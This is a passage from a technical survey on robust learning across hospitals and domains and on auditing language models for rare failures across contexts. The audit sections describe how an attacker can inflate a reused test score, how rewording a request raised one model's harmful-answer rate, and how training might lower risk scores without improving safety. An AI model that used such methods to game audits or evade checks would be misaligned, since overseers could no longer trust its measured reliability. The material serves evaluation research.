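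Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, explain what smoothing does to the objective. If each group's weight is proportional to e^(ηL), where L is its current loss, the learner is minimising

(1/η)·ln Σ e^(ηL)

instead of the largest loss. This quantity exceeds the largest loss by at most ln k/η. A large η keeps the two close but lets the weights concentrate, while a small η keeps the weights even and moves the objective towards the average.

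They trained a language model on problems with checkable answers. On the MATH benchmark, standard training with equal weights solved 33.9% of the worst group's problems at the first attempt. Group DRO raised this to 37.7%, but its weights concentrated on about 12 groups. A version that smoothed the loss estimates over time kept about 24 groups active and reached 39.6%. Their main experiments grouped problems by how often the model currently solved them, so a problem changed groups as the model improved. The theory does not cover these changing groups because it assumes k fixed distributions. The main results are also averages over benchmarks. For an 8-billion-parameter model, for example, the average share of problems solved at least once in eight attempts rose from 62.0% to 67.6%.

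In *Multi-Task GRPO*, Ramesh, Ji and colleagues (2026) train one model on several kinds of reasoning task, including arithmetic puzzles, logic puzzles and abstract patterns. They start from GRPO, a common training method that generates several answers to each prompt and rewards those that are better than the others. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, none is better than the others, so the prompt has no effect on training. The training loss can therefore be zero both for a task that the model has mastered and for one that it always fails. This makes the loss useless for setting group weights, so they use the rewards instead.

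Giving weight only to the worst task made the weights jump from one task to another and left the arithmetic puzzles with almost no weight after the first few steps. The final method also accounts for how fast each task is improving, and draws extra prompts to replace those that have no effect. Its accuracy on the worst task was 16 to 28 points higher than that of GRPO with equal task weights. Its lead over DAPO, which already discards uninformative prompts, was only 6 points, so the adaptive weights probably explain only part of the larger gain.

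### Preferences of different user groups

Developers also train language models on people's preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to produce responses with high predicted rewards. Here the groups are sets of users who want different things. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) applies group DRO to a variant without a separate reward model. Since minimising the largest loss can make the average worse, it also proposes the objective

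(1 − χ)·(average loss) + χ·(largest loss),

in which χ runs from 0 for ordinary training to 1 for group DRO.

These methods can fail the group they are meant to protect if that group is also small. MaxMin-RLHF (Chakraborty et al., 2024) learns a separate reward model for each group, then maximises the lowest of the groups' rewards. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) repeated one of its experiments in *SharedRep-RLHF*, in which a majority of users wanted positive film reviews and a minority wanted concise ones. The minority had to supply about 20% of the data before its results came close to the majority's. With a smaller share, the minority's reward model was so inaccurate that maximising the predicted reward did little to satisfy the minority's actual preferences.

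This problem comes from learning each distribution separately, and Mukherjee and colleagues again address it by sharing data. Their reward models have a common part, trained on everyone's comparisons, and a small separate part for each group. If the minority supplies 1,000 of 10,000 comparisons, the common part can still use all 10,000. The method's win rate rose by up to 20%, with the clearest gains when the minority was small. The max-min objective still needs more data than ordinary RLHF, because the learner has to identify the worst-off group. The extra samples number on the order of 1/Δ⁴, where Δ is the smallest gap between groups in a measure of how widely their preferred responses vary. Ignoring constants, this is 625 samples for a gap of 0.2 and 10,000 for a gap of 0.1.

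A model that can give each group different responses does not have to compromise between groups. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) trains a single model that takes the user's group as an input, using one comparison from each user. It measures distortion, the factor by which average satisfaction can fall short of that of the best fixed mix of responses. Its bound on distortion holds for every group in a list, even if the groups overlap. The number of comparisons needed grows with the logarithm of the number of groups and with the inverse of the smallest group's share of users. In experiments with people's ratings of coffee and with ratings generated by language models, distortion was lower in every group than with methods that ignore group membership.

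## Distributions that were never sampled

The guarantees so far concern the k hospitals that supplied the data. They extend at no extra cost to any mixture of those hospitals' patients. If a share λᵢ of a new clinic's patients come from the same distribution as the patients at hospital i, the error of h at the clinic is

Σᵢ λᵢ·errᵢ(h).

As in group DRO, this weighted average cannot exceed the largest errᵢ(h). A predictor that errs on 5% of patients at one hospital and 10% at another will err on 8.5% of patients at a clinic that gets 30% of its patients from the first hospital's population and 70% from the second's.

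Mohri, Sivek and Suresh (2019) built a learning objective on this fact in *Agnostic Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many devices, such as phones, train one model while their data stay on the device. The mix of users during training may differ from the mix later, for instance because a phone takes part only while it is charging. Mohri and colleagues therefore minimise the largest loss over all mixtures of the devices' distributions, or over a smaller set of mixtures if the developer knows something about the proportions. *Communication-Efficient Distributionally Robust Federated Averaging with Multi-Source Data* (2026) also models the true distribution as a mixture of the clients' distributions with unknown weights.

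A small departure from a mixture has a limited effect on error. If 95% of the clinic's patients come from a mixture of the sampled hospitals and 5% from anywhere else, the error is at most five percentage points above the worst hospital's. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) gives a more general bound, which adds a constant times the Wasserstein distance between the new distribution and the mixture. This distance measures how far probability must move to turn one distribution into the other.

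A guarantee for the k sampled distributions implies nothing about an arbitrary new one. Suppose a new hospital sees only one kind of patient, and none of the k sampled hospitals sees that kind. The data from the k hospitals look the same whether these patients are all ill or all healthy, so in one of the two cases a fixed predictor is wrong about every patient at the new hospital.

A randomised predictor must still err at least half the time in one of the cases. This holds even with unlimited data from the k hospitals, and even if some predictor in H is perfect everywhere, including at the new hospital, as long as H contains both ways of labelling the unseen patients. Any guarantee for new hospitals therefore needs an assumption that links them to the old ones.

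### Hospitals as random draws

Dwork, Hu and Shao assume that the hospitals are themselves random draws from a meta-distribution P, which is a probability distribution over distributions. The learner sees data from k hospitals drawn from P and outputs a predictor h. It succeeds if

Pr[err_D(h) > τ] ≤ γ,

where D is a new hospital drawn from P. With τ = 0.3 and γ = 0.01, the error may exceed 30% at no more than one new hospital in a hundred. The learner must succeed with probability at least 1 − δ. Some predictor in H must do better than τ, by a margin α, at essentially every hospital that P can produce.

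This resembles realizable learning, with hospitals in place of patients. A predictor passes at a hospital if its error there is below τ − α and fails if its error is above τ. At least one predictor passes everywhere, and the learner looks for one that seldom fails. For a finite class, the same counting argument as in the realizable case gives ln(|H|/δ)/γ hospitals. A class of a million predictors needs about 1,840 hospitals for γ = δ = 0.01. With 100 hospitals and the same δ, the bound on γ is 0.18.

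Infinite classes need a measure of capacity that takes the place of VC dimension. Dwork, Hu and Shao call a set of hospitals shattered if, for every way of dividing it into two groups, some predictor in H passes at every hospital in the first group and fails at every hospital in the second. The domain shattering dimension D is the size of the largest such set. ("Domain" is their word for a distribution.)

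For example, let τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, so that passing means an error below 0.2. The class contains four predictors, which call a patient ill if a blood value is above 1, 2, 3 or 4. Two hospitals have these patients:

- At hospital A, everyone is ill. The value is 2.5 for 40% of patients and 5 for the rest.
- At hospital B, 18% of patients are ill with a value of 1.5, 18% are healthy with a value of 3.5, and the rest are ill with a value of 5.

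| Cutoff | Error at A | Error at B | Result at A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.18 | pass, pass |
| 2 | 0 | 0.36 | pass, fail |
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.36 | fail, fail |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.18 | fail, pass |

All four combinations occur, so the class shatters the pair and D = 2, although cutoffs have VC dimension 1. Without the last cutoff, D would be 1, because any predictor that passes at B would also pass at A. If τ were 0.5, no predictor would fail anywhere, so D would be 0 and the learner could choose any predictor without sampling any hospitals.

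The threshold τ must be the same for all hospitals, whereas an older measure, the fat-shattering dimension, lets it vary from one hospital to another. Dwork, Hu and Shao point out that this dimension can be large even when every predictor has error below τ at every hospital, so there is nothing to learn.

### How many hospitals

The learner uses min-max ERM, with error estimates that are correct to within ε at every sampled hospital. If some predictor in H has an error of at most τ − α − 2ε everywhere, the chosen one passes at all k sampled hospitals. Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, it fails at a share of new hospitals of order at most

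(D·log² k + log(1/δ))/k.

The proof introduces a second sample of k hospitals. A predictor that fails at more than a share γ of all hospitals would probably fail at more than γk/2 of the second sample. If it fails at none of the first sample, then a random shuffle of the 2k hospitals must have put every failure in the second half. The chance of this is at most (1 − γ/4)ᵏ for any one pattern of passes and failures. The remaining step is to count the patterns. Errors between τ − α and τ are neither passes nor failures, which raises the bound on the number of patterns from about k^D to about k^(D·log k). The logarithm of this number is about D·log² k, which explains the square in the final bound.

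The matching lower bound, of order (D + log(1/δ))/k, needs a slightly larger family of hospitals because the original may be too easy. If every hospital sees different patients, a learner that knows the family may already know a predictor that is best at all of them. Dwork, Hu and Shao therefore give each of the D shattered hospitals a twin, which has the same patients with the opposite labels, diluted with cases that every predictor in H gets right. In the example with τ = 0.3 and α = 0.1, no predictor can have an error below 0.22 at both a hospital and its twin. A coin toss decides which of the two exists, so a learner that has not seen that hospital can only guess. If these hospitals make up a share 4γ of all hospitals, the learner must draw about D/(16γ) hospitals to see enough of them. Adding the twins does not change D, but this lower bound applies to a threshold slightly below τ.

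The table gives the number of hospitals for γ = 0.01 and δ = 0.01. The lower bound includes its constants, while the upper bound keeps its logarithms but omits its constants.

| D | Hospitals that may be necessary | Hospitals that suffice, constants omitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 8,700 |
| 2 | 96 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 96 | 141,000 |
| 100 | 625 | 2.1 million |

The 96 comes from the failure probability alone. With fewer hospitals, the sample is too likely to contain none of the unusual ones. Most of the gap between the columns is due to log² k, which is already 82 for 8,700 hospitals.

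Dwork, Hu and Shao prove that D can exceed the VC dimension d by at most a factor of order log(1/α), and that some classes reach this order. If a class shatters D hospitals, it contains 2^D predictors, and any two of them differ in error by more than α at some hospital. About D/α² patients from each hospital are enough to preserve these differences, so the 2^D predictors must all label the combined sample differently. The Sauer–Shelah lemma limits the number of labellings, and therefore D. For cutoffs on a single blood value, the margin matters because shattering more hospitals requires the error at each to rise and fall more often as the cutoff moves, which leaves less room for each change. The construction of Dwork, Hu and Shao shatters four hospitals at a margin of 0.01 and seven at 0.001.

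It follows that any class learnable from one distribution is also learnable in this sense. However, learning it may require an impractical number of hospitals. In the running example, with d = 1,000 and a margin of 0.05, D could be about 3,000, ignoring constants, and the lower bound would be about 19,000 hospitals. D may be far smaller if the hospitals are alike, but Dwork, Hu and Shao note that it is generally difficult to compute.

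### How many patients

Min-max ERM also needs about d/ε² patients from every sampled hospital. For D = 1, this means 8,700 hospitals with 400,000 patients each, or 3.5 billion in total. *Rural Readiness* (Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu, 2026) reduces this total by letting the chosen predictor do badly at a small share of the sampled hospitals too.

Their learner repeatedly picks one of the sampled hospitals at random, draws a small batch of patients there, and gives a mark to every predictor whose error on the batch is too high. It outputs the predictor with the fewest marks. Picking hospitals at random is enough to detect predictors that fail at more than 1% of the sampled hospitals. Suppose some predictor in H has an error of at most 0.1 at every hospital and the learner aims for 0.2. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, it needs about d/γ = 100,000 batches of 20 patients, or 2 million patients,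 however many hospitals there are.

The share of new hospitals with high error is then at most γ plus a term that shrinks as k grows. The number of hospitals the learner needs still depends on D.

### Most hospitals are not all hospitals

A guarantee with γ = 0.01 allows failure at about 100 of 10,000 new hospitals, and it puts no limit on the error at those 100. Lowering γ to 0.001 would take at least ten times as many sampled hospitals and still allow about ten failures.

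Eastwood, Robey and colleagues (2022) proposed a similar aim in *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization*. They choose a share of domains, say 99%, and seek the predictor whose error stays below the lowest possible limit on that share. With few training domains, the largest observed error may be well below the true 99th percentile, so their algorithm fits a smooth distribution to the observed errors, with a tail that extends beyond the largest one. The length of that tail depends on the smoothing method, so choosing a method amounts to making an assumption about domains that nobody has observed.

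Both approaches also require the sampled hospitals to be random draws from the same meta-distribution as the new ones. This is doubtful in the case that motivated Dwork, Hu and Shao, transferring knowledge from well-funded research hospitals to remote communities. Research hospitals take part because they have data and money, so a sample of them provides little evidence about how often a predictor fails in rural clinics.

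The sampling model does not cover a user or attacker who chooses the distribution. If failures occur at 1% of hospitals, a random draw selects one of those hospitals with probability 0.01, but someone who knows which ones they are can pick one every time.

Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu study this harder case, in which an adversary may choose both the sampled hospitals and the new one. Since no absolute guarantee is possible, they compare the learner's predictor with others that also fit the sampled hospitals. Suppose some predictor in H has an error of at most a at all k sampled hospitals, and let b be slightly higher than a. The predictors in H with an error of at most b at every sampled hospital are called survivors. At any new hospital, the learner's predictor must have an error at most ε above that of the worst survivor there. This guarantees a low error only at hospitals where every survivor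 has a low error.

Even this conditional guarantee takes about

k·d·b/(b − a)²

samples, up to logarithmic factors, so the costs of the hospitals multiply again. In the hard case, only one predictor survives, and at the new hospital every other member of H does no better than a coin toss. The learner must therefore identify the survivor exactly, which is expensive for the same reason as in the lower bound for proper learners. Allowing survivors to fail at a share γ of the sampled hospitals replaces k by 1/γ. This lowers the number of samples, but it adds survivors and so weakens the guarantee.

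A few labelled patients from the new hospital do not help in the worst case. Dwork, Ghasemi and Hu prove that the requirement for the old hospitals remains until the new one supplies on the order of d/ε² patients, which is 400,000 in the running example. With that many, the learner could learn from the new hospital alone.

### Assuming more about how hospitals differ

Stronger guarantees are possible if the developer knows something about how new distributions relate to old ones, for example that they are close. The H-divergence between two hospitals is the largest difference in error between them for any predictor in H. If the H-divergence between a new hospital and a sampled one is at most 0.05, then a predictor in H with an error of 0.10 at the sampled hospital has an error of at most 0.15 at the new one.

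Closeness also limits the domain shattering dimension D. If every possible hospital is within α/2 of one of N reference hospitals, D is at most N, because no predictor can pass at one hospital and fail at another that is close to the same reference. Dwork, Hu and Shao give an example in which all hospitals label patients the same way and the frequency of each kind of patient stays within a fixed factor of a common baseline. If each frequency is between 0.9 and 1/0.9 times the baseline, errors at any two hospitals differ by a factor of at most 1.23, so if the error is 0.30 at one hospital, it is at most 0.37 at any other.

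But a developer without data from the new hospital cannot check how close it is. In *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?*, Zheng (2026) bounds the average excess error on new domains by a term for the training domains plus a multiple of their average Jensen–Shannon distance from the new ones. Zheng concedes that training cannot reduce the distance term, which can also be large. If 43% of patients are ill at one hospital and 57% at another, that difference alone makes the distance about 0.1, which adds at least 0.28 to the bound.

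Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization*, assume that domains are drawn from a meta-distribution. They also assume that all domains share one labelling rule and stay close to a common reference distribution, and they call domain generalisation without such restrictions infeasible. They bound the average error over domains, so the error on some domains can still be high.

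Another option is to list the changes that may occur. Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024), in *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, start from a single source and a known set T of transformations, such as rotating a scan or masking part of it. The learner can generate the transformed scans itself, so it needs no data from other hospitals. It then runs min-max ERM on the transformed copies of its sample. The number of samples is of order

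(d_T + log(1/δ))/ε²,

where d_T is the VC dimension of the class formed by first transforming an input and then applying a predictor from H.

For linear transformations, d_T is no larger than d if the predictors begin with an arbitrary linear map, as many neural networks do. In the running example, 400,000 samples from one hospital would then be enough for infinitely many distributions. Other transformations can require many more samples. Montasser and colleagues construct classes of VC dimension 1 with arbitrarily large d_T, for which a learner that must output a member of H needs on the order of d_T samples.

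This guarantee covers the worst transformation in T, so it holds even if an attacker chooses which one to apply. But the attacker must choose before seeing the individual input, as with a printed patch designed to fool a classifier on any image. The transformations must also leave the correct label unchanged. Rotating a scan usually preserves the label, but masking the part that contains a tumour does not. The guarantee does not cover a new scanner that changes images in a way not included in T.

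Causal approaches instead assume that one mechanism is the same everywhere. In the usual version, which Eastwood and colleagues describe, this mechanism is the process that produces the label from its causes, while the inputs may change in any way. Suppose smoking raises the risk of a disease equally at every hospital. A mark left by a portable scanner also predicts the disease, but only at hospitals that use this scanner for their sickest patients. A predictor that relies on the mark may fail at other hospitals, whereas risks calculated from smoking remain correct even where smoking is much more common.

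The learner does not know which inputs are causes, so it looks for relationships that stay the same across the training hospitals. If they all use the portable scanner in the same way, the mark looks as reliable as smoking. Eastwood and colleagues prove that, under further conditions, their method finds the causal predictor as the required share of domains approaches 100%. They also caution that assumptions about the possible kinds of change are often hard to justify and impossible to test. One such assumption is that the mechanism stays fixed, which fails if a new hospital diagnoses the disease by different criteria.

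## Checking a finished model across contexts

A developer with a finished model only has to measure how often it fails in each context where people will use it, such as medical questions, legal questions or conversations with children. If the developer fixes the model before drawing the test samples, there is only one failure rate to estimate in each context. The number of tests needed therefore doesn't depend on the model's number of parameters or on the VC dimension d, which matters when a learner compares many predictors.

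### Sample sizes for an audit

Suppose a model fails at rate q in some context, and the developer observes a rate q̂ on n independent tests. Hoeffding's inequality gives

Pr[|q̂ − q| ≥ ε] ≤ 2e^(−2nε²).

With k contexts, the chance that at least one of the k estimates is off by ε or more is at most k times as large. Setting 2k·e^(−2nε²) equal to δ and solving for n gives

n = ln(2k/δ)/(2ε²) tests per context.

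For k = 100, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, this is about 1,660 tests per context, or 166,000 in all. Unlike the sample sizes for learning, these figures include all constants, so a developer could use them directly. The tests show how often the model fails, but not whether another model in the class would fail less often.

A margin of five percentage points is useless for serious failures, which should almost never happen. For these, the developer can ask what follows if the tests produce no failures at all. By the same bound as for a bad predictor in the realizable case, a model that fails at rate p or higher passes n tests in a row with probability at most e^(−pn). Making this at most δ/k in each context takes

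n = ln(k/δ)/p tests per context.

| Claim, with 95% confidence | One context alone | Each of 100 contexts | All 100 together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure rate known to within 5 points | 740 | 1,660 | 166,000 |
| Below 1 in 10,000, after no failures | 30,000 | 76,000 | 7.6 million |
| Below 1 in a million, after no failures | 3 million | 7.6 million | 760 million |

Requiring all hundred claims to hold at once only doubles or triples the number of tests per context, because that number grows logarithmically with the number of contexts. The total is large because every context needs its own tests. If the developer spread 76,000 tests evenly over the hundred contexts, each would get 760, enough to certify a failure rate below 1 in 100.

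A model must also fail much less often than the certified limit to be likely to pass. To have a 95% chance of no failures in 7.6 million tests, it needs a failure rate of about 1 in 150 million, although the tests certify a rate of only 1 in 10,000. Allowing a few failures makes it easier for a good model to pass. If the developer accepts up to five failures per context, the same certificate requires about 174,000 tests per context, and a model that fails once in 200,000 uses in every context has about a 97% chance of passing.

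Published evaluations are often much smaller. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) mentions one in which a version of OpenAI's o4-mini never showed a certain misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. If the runs were independent, this rules out only failure rates above about 1 in 900.

### Reusing a test set

These calculations fail if the developer revises the model after seeing the results and then tests it on the same examples. Suppose a test set contains yes-or-no questions and a model guesses the answers at random. The developer changes the model's answer to one question, keeps the change if the score rises, and moves on to the next question. The score eventually reaches 100%, but the model still gets only half of new questions right.

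*Signed Compression Progress on a Sealed Audit is Goodhart-Resistant* (2026) simulates an attacker who sees only the scores. With 200 test examples and 8,000 attempts, the attacker inflated the score by 3.24, about twice the permitted error of 1.64, and succeeded in all 20 runs. The attack failed in every run when the test set had at least 3,200 examples, and also when each score came from a fresh subsample.

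The safest remedy is to draw new tests for every version. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) does this, fixing each version before collecting its test sample and dividing the permitted failure probability among the versions. For 20 versions and a margin of five points, this takes about 2,260 tests per context for each version, or about 45,000 per context in total.

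Reusing the test set requires fewer tests if the developer learns only whether each version passed. The next version can then depend on the test set only through the sequence of passes and failures so far. Over 20 versions, fewer than 2²⁰ models could arise, and the auditor can treat them all as if the developer had fixed them in advance. This replaces ln(2k/δ) with ln(2k·2²⁰/δ), so about 4,430 tests per context are enough for all 20 versions. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) applies the same idea to AI agents that revise themselves against a fixed benchmark.

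Other methods release more information. Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism (2015) reports a new score only if it is significantly better than the previous best. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015), analysts can query a held-out data set only through an algorithm that limits what they can learn about it. According to *Efficient Adaptive Data Analysis over Dense Data Distributions* (2026), the sample size needed to answer T adaptive queries grows as √T with existing efficient methods. It grows only as log T with other methods, but these can take exponential time.

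In practice, reusing test data has caused less overfitting than the worst case suggests. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) cites an analysis of more than a hundred machine-learning competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting. One possible reason is that a short description is often enough to specify a model to an expert who has not seen the test results. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) attributes this explanation to Arora and Zhang. There are at most 2ᵇ descriptions of b bits, so the counting argument for pass-or-fail results also applies.

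When researchers retested image classifiers on fresh data, the models' accuracy changed but their ranking barely did. This is only partly reassuring for an audit, because a ranking is enough to choose the best model but not to support a claim about every context, which depends on the failure rates.

### Imperfect graders and related prompts

Someone or something has to decide whether each response is a failure, and with millions of responses this is usually another language model. If this judge detects a share TPR of real failures and wrongly flags a share FPR of acceptable responses, a model with failure rate α gets flagged at a rate of

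FPR + (TPR − FPR)·α.

*Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both shares from a small set of responses with correct labels, then tests the flagged rate against this adjusted threshold. The correction works well for common failures, but when failures are rare, most flagged responses are false alarms. With TPR = 90% and FPR = 1%, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 raises the flagged rate from 1% to only 1.0089%. The developer needs more than a million tests in a context to reduce the sampling noise to the size of that difference, and must know FPR just as precisely.

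People could instead review every flagged response, which means about 760 reviews per context for 76,000 tests. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the only remaining errors are the failures the judge misses. A judge that misses 10% of failures raises the number of tests needed from 76,000 to about 84,500. But measuring this miss rate requires a collection of real failures, which are scarce if the model is good.

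The tests must also be independent draws from the context. Suppose a developer writes 760 prompts and rewords each a hundred times, and the model either fails on all versions of a prompt or on none. The 76,000 tests then provide only as much information as 760 independent ones, so a perfect score is enough to certify a failure rate below 1 in 100, not 1 in 10,000. Real rewordings are less alike than this, but related prompts still provide less information than the same number of independent ones.

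### Concentrating the tests

Running the same number of tests in every context wastes effort on contexts that are clearly acceptable. A sequential audit tests in batches and stops testing a context once its failure rate is clearly above or below the limit. The developer cannot rely on an ordinary confidence interval recomputed after each batch, because each new interval is another chance to miss the true failure rate. Confidence sequences solve this problem with slightly wider intervals that all contain the true rate with the chosen probability, however many batches are run.

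Suppose the limit is 30%, and the model fails 5% of the time in 95 contexts and 25% of the time in the other five. By Hoeffding's inequality, each context with a 25-point margin needs about 61 tests, and each with a five-point margin needs about 1,520. The sequential audit therefore needs roughly 13,400 tests, compared with 152,000 if every context gets 1,520. Both figures leave out the extra tests needed for repeated looks at the data and some allowance for chance fluctuations.

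There is no such saving when confirming, from tests without any failures, that a good model's failure rate is below 1 in 10,000. Each context needs its full 76,000 clean tests, since fewer would not rule out a rate above the limit. Sequential testing can still reject a bad model early. If the model fails once in a hundred uses in one of the contexts, even dividing the tests equally among contexts typically reveals a failure there after about 10,000 tests in total.

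Within a context, testing can focus on the prompts most likely to produce failures. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) samples five responses to each prompt and trains a classifier to predict each prompt's risk of failure. It then retests prompts with no failures so far, starting with those at highest predicted risk. This finds failures sooner, but the failure rate on the selected prompts overstates the rate in the whole context.

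Importance sampling corrects for the selection. If the original distribution produces a prompt x with probability P(x) and the tester draws it with probability Q(x), each failure on x counts as P(x)/Q(x) failures. Suppose a risky kind of prompt makes up 2% of the context and the tester draws it half the time. Each failure on such a prompt then counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 failures, so the average over all tests still equals the original failure rate.

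*Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu et al., 2026) applied this method to school mathematics problems with interchangeable names and numbers. The models' failures were highly concentrated in particular values. On one type of problem, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures involved the fraction 2/7. Measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% takes 10 million ordinary samples. By learning which values caused failures and sampling them more often, Kim and colleagues needed up to 156 times fewer samples for the same precision.

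In another of their examples, the saving was only about 4 to 16. The method also needs some failures to learn from, and Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem type where failures were too rare to observe. If the search misses an entire kind of failure, the estimate can be much too low and still look precise.

### Failures too rare to count

Several groups have tried to estimate failure rates from tests that would normally contain no failures. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the probability that a random input makes a small model produce a particular token, which is a word or part of a word. They used models with one, two and four layers, and tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. They measured the true probabilities with about 4.3 billion samples, but limited each estimation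 method to about 65,000 runs of the model.

Their importance-sampling methods search for inputs that make the token more likely. Another method doesn't need to find such an input. It splits each of the model's activations (the numbers it computes between input and output) into two uncorrelated parts, then recombines parts from different inputs. This turns n inputs into n² artificial activations, so 65,000 inputs yield about four billion. However, uncorrelated parts can still be dependent, and treating them as independent can bias the estimate.

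Importance sampling was more accurate overall, and both approaches beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling depends on finding the dangerous inputs. Wu and Hilton point out that for a model that computes a cryptographic hash, finding an input that gives a particular output is infeasible, although the output's probability is easy to estimate by treating the hash as random.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) break a rare event into a series of more common steps. If one activation in ten reaches a first level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for eight levels, the probability of reaching the last is 1 in 100 million. Their method was usually more accurate than recombining activations when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally. When underestimates counted much more heavily, recombination could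 do better because it tends to overestimate. Auditors looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer that bias.

### Borrowing failures from a less safe model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a developer can miss by checking only one response per request. On 313 harmful requests, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% when it always chose the most likely next token. With 10,000 random responses per request, it answered 74% of the requests harmfully at least once. When checking longer responses, a developer can often use a less safe version of the same model.

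They then altered the model's activations to make harmful answers more common and used importance sampling to recover the original model's rates. This method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct counting. The rates also depended heavily on wording. Phi-4 had an estimated chance of about 1 in a million of giving a harmful answer to one request, but an ordinary rewording raised it to 19%. Testing a single wording therefore gives little information about a whole context.

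In *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri (2026) mix the next-token scores of a safe model and a less safe one to create a series of models between them. They measure the failure rate in the models that fail often, fit a straight line to its logarithm, and extend the line to the safe model. This method matched direct sampling at identifying which requests the safe model would comply with at least once in 100,000 attempts, while using up to 30 times fewer responses.

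The straight line is an empirical pattern, and a reader's comment on the post describes how it could mislead. Suppose the safe model calls a user a "numbskull" once in a million responses and a "buffoon" once in 100,000, while the unsafe model uses only "numbskull". Extrapolation then puts the safe model's insult rate at 1 in a million, about one-eleventh of the true rate.

Reichherzer and colleagues need labelled responses from only one point on such a path. Their path runs through two versions of a model, before and after safety training, and extends beyond the less safe version until failures are common. A number α marks the position on the path, with α = −1 for the safer version. For each sampled failure, they compute how quickly its log probability changes with α. The average of these rates over the sampled failures is the slope of the log failure rate.

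In one of their examples, 124 of 1,024 responses (12%) failed at α = 4.5. If the slope there were 1.5, the estimated rate at α = −1 would be 0.12·e^(−1.5 × 5.5), or about 1 in 32,000. A slope of 1.3 would triple that estimate, so it is sensitive to small errors in the slope.

The method's estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts for 37 of 41 failure rates in code-writing tasks, which went as low as a few in 100,000. Importance sampling was more accurate when the less safe model failed in the same ways as the safer one, but could otherwise be far off. In one case, its estimate was about one eightieth of the directly measured rate.

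If the same success rate held across a hundred contexts, about ten estimates would be wrong by more than a factor of three, and the developer would not know which. The method uses roughly 1,000 labelled responses per context, far fewer than 7.6 million, but it only provides an estimate and does not guarantee its accuracy.

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples every continuation from the original model, without using a second one. It spends more of the sampling budget on continuing partly written responses that seem to be heading towards a failure, so it still depends on recognising those responses.

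### Forecasting the riskiest prompts

Another source of uncertainty is that a deployed model will receive many more prompts than any test set contains. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate the probability p that the model responds to each test prompt in a specified harmful way. This estimate is informative even if no sampled response is harmful. They then look at how p grows among the riskiest prompts and extend the trend to the larger number of prompts expected in deployment.

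The method converts p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line to the ten highest scores as a function of the logarithm of how rare they are. Along this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time prompts become ten times rarer. Suppose the first two rows below come from 1,000 test prompts.

| How rare the prompt is | −ln p | Probability p of a harmful response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 9.2 | 0.01% |
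| 1 in 1,000 | 4.6 | 1% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.3 | 10% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.15 | 32% |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability of a harmful response to any prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Most of these tests used the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

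The forecasts covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of prompts and assumed that test prompts and later prompts come from the same distribution. Angell and colleagues made similar forecasts with their own probability estimates and found them reliable. However, they split rewordings of the same 309 requests at random between the test set and the simulated deployment, so nearly every request appeared in both, which made the test easier than one with entirely new requests.

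*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) examines when these forecasts fail. The forecasts require the straight line to continue far beyond the data and the test set to include the kinds of prompt that turn out to be riskiest. On real user prompts marked as toxic, Schwarzer and Niekum forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word, and the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested.

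Schwarzer and Niekum propose training the model itself so that its risks follow the line more closely. In a game where the model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60. A gentler version reduced it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. They warn that this training may lower a model's risk scores without making it safer, so they recommend checking the model with measurements not used in training.

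Forecasts from common prompts cannot reveal a rare kind of prompt that the model handles differently. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a prompt that occurs once in a hundred million uses and makes a model likely to comply with a request it should refuse. A million tests would probably not include it, but ten billion uses would include it about a hundred times. The zero-failure bound still holds in this case because it does not depend on the shape of the tail. But a million tests without a failure in a single context show only that the failure rate there is below about 3 in a million, which allows up to about 30,000 failures in ten billion uses.

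## What a worst-case claim about a model's behaviour would need

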